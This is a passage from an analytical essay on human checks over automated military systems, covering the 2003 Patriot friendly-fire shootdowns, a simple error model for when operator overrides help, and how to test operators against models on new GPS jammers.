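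On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when, as it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

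The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because a power failure had disabled its transponder without any warning to its crew. Patriot's computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile, so the operators had no independent evidence, even though the missing reply looked like confirmation.

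The crew lacked other evidence that might have saved the Tornado. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

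The American inquiry found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley describes how this failed. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no enemy missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18, whose pilot died.

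The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in that war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged, Patriot could kill allied aircrew even if it very rarely misclassified aircraft.

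Hawley also faults the crews' training. They spent too much time on fixed drills and too little on critical thinking, which he thinks left them as brittle as the software. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events did not go as scripted.

### When a human check helps

Suppose a decision has two options, such as trusting the GPS position or ignoring it. A model chooses wrongly with probability e. The operator overrides a wrong choice with probability d and a right one with probability f. After the check, the error rate is:

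$$e(1-d)+(1-e)f$$

The check reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. The table applies this condition to an operator who catches 70 per cent of the model's errors.

| Model's error rate | Check helps if the operator overrides fewer than |
| --- | --- |
| 1%, as with familiar jammers | 0.7% of right choices |
| 10% | 7.8% of right choices |
| 50%, as a new jammer might cause | 70% of right choices |

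Even a careful operator can easily make a good model's results worse on familiar signals, but can be very valuable against a new jammer. Nobody knows the model's error rate on that jammer, so the system needs another trigger for calling the operator, such as an unfamiliarity alarm or a filter's failure to restore the satellite signals. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly trusting GPS could send a weapon into a town, more false overrides would be acceptable.

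To catch errors without overriding too many right choices, the operator needs evidence that the model didn't use, such as the raw spectrogram, a second sensor or a call from another unit. An operator who sees only the model's label and score can do little more than override at random. Random overrides make d, the share of errors caught, equal to f, the share of right choices overridden, so they help only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

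The operator also needs time to examine that evidence. When a receiver must pick a filter within a fraction of a second, an operator can't check the choice first, but could still review it afterwards or choose the next day's settings.

Authority to override the machine also matters, both formally and in practice. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who overrides the AI and is wrong may look negligent, while one who follows it can claim to have used the best tool available. A force that wants real checks would have to protect people who override a machine for good reasons and turn out to be wrong. The controls must also do what operators think they do, and they did not when the F-18 was shot down.

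### The case for the machine

People who favour more automation can answer that human errors kill too, and that machines may make fewer errors overall. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on USS Vincennes correctly identified the approaching aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected that identification. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Even Hawley, who has worked on such systems for more than 35 years, supports near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, where operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed.

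This argument is strong for familiar threats but weaker for new ones, because a good overall record may include very few of them. Xu and colleagues found that image models usually beat people on clear or lightly distorted pictures, but people often did better when the pictures were heavily blurred. Human accuracy also varied less across types of distortion.

The jamming studies described earlier mostly compare models with other models, so they can't show whether operators or models do better against a new jammer. A fair test would give both the same signals, time limit and outside information. It would also have to include the equipment and working conditions of real service, because an alert volunteer in a ten-minute experiment may perform much better than a tired operator at the end of a watch.

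A test comparing operators with models would need signals that are new to both. That is hard to establish for people, who have no recorded training set to check. Xu and colleagues address this by measuring how much each distortion lowers human accuracy, then comparing people and models at matched levels of difficulty. Testers would need to record false alarms as well as misses. They would also need to record which jammers each operator and model missed, because average error rates would not show the shared failures that could ground a whole fleet.

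Above all, the test would need many different jammers. Suppose models miss 10 per cent of new jammers and operators miss 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need to try about 60 new jammers on the models and about 60 on the operators. A thousand recordings of one jammer would count as one jammer. At ten new jammers a year, collecting 60 would take six years, and by then the models, the operators' training and the enemy's equipment would all have changed.
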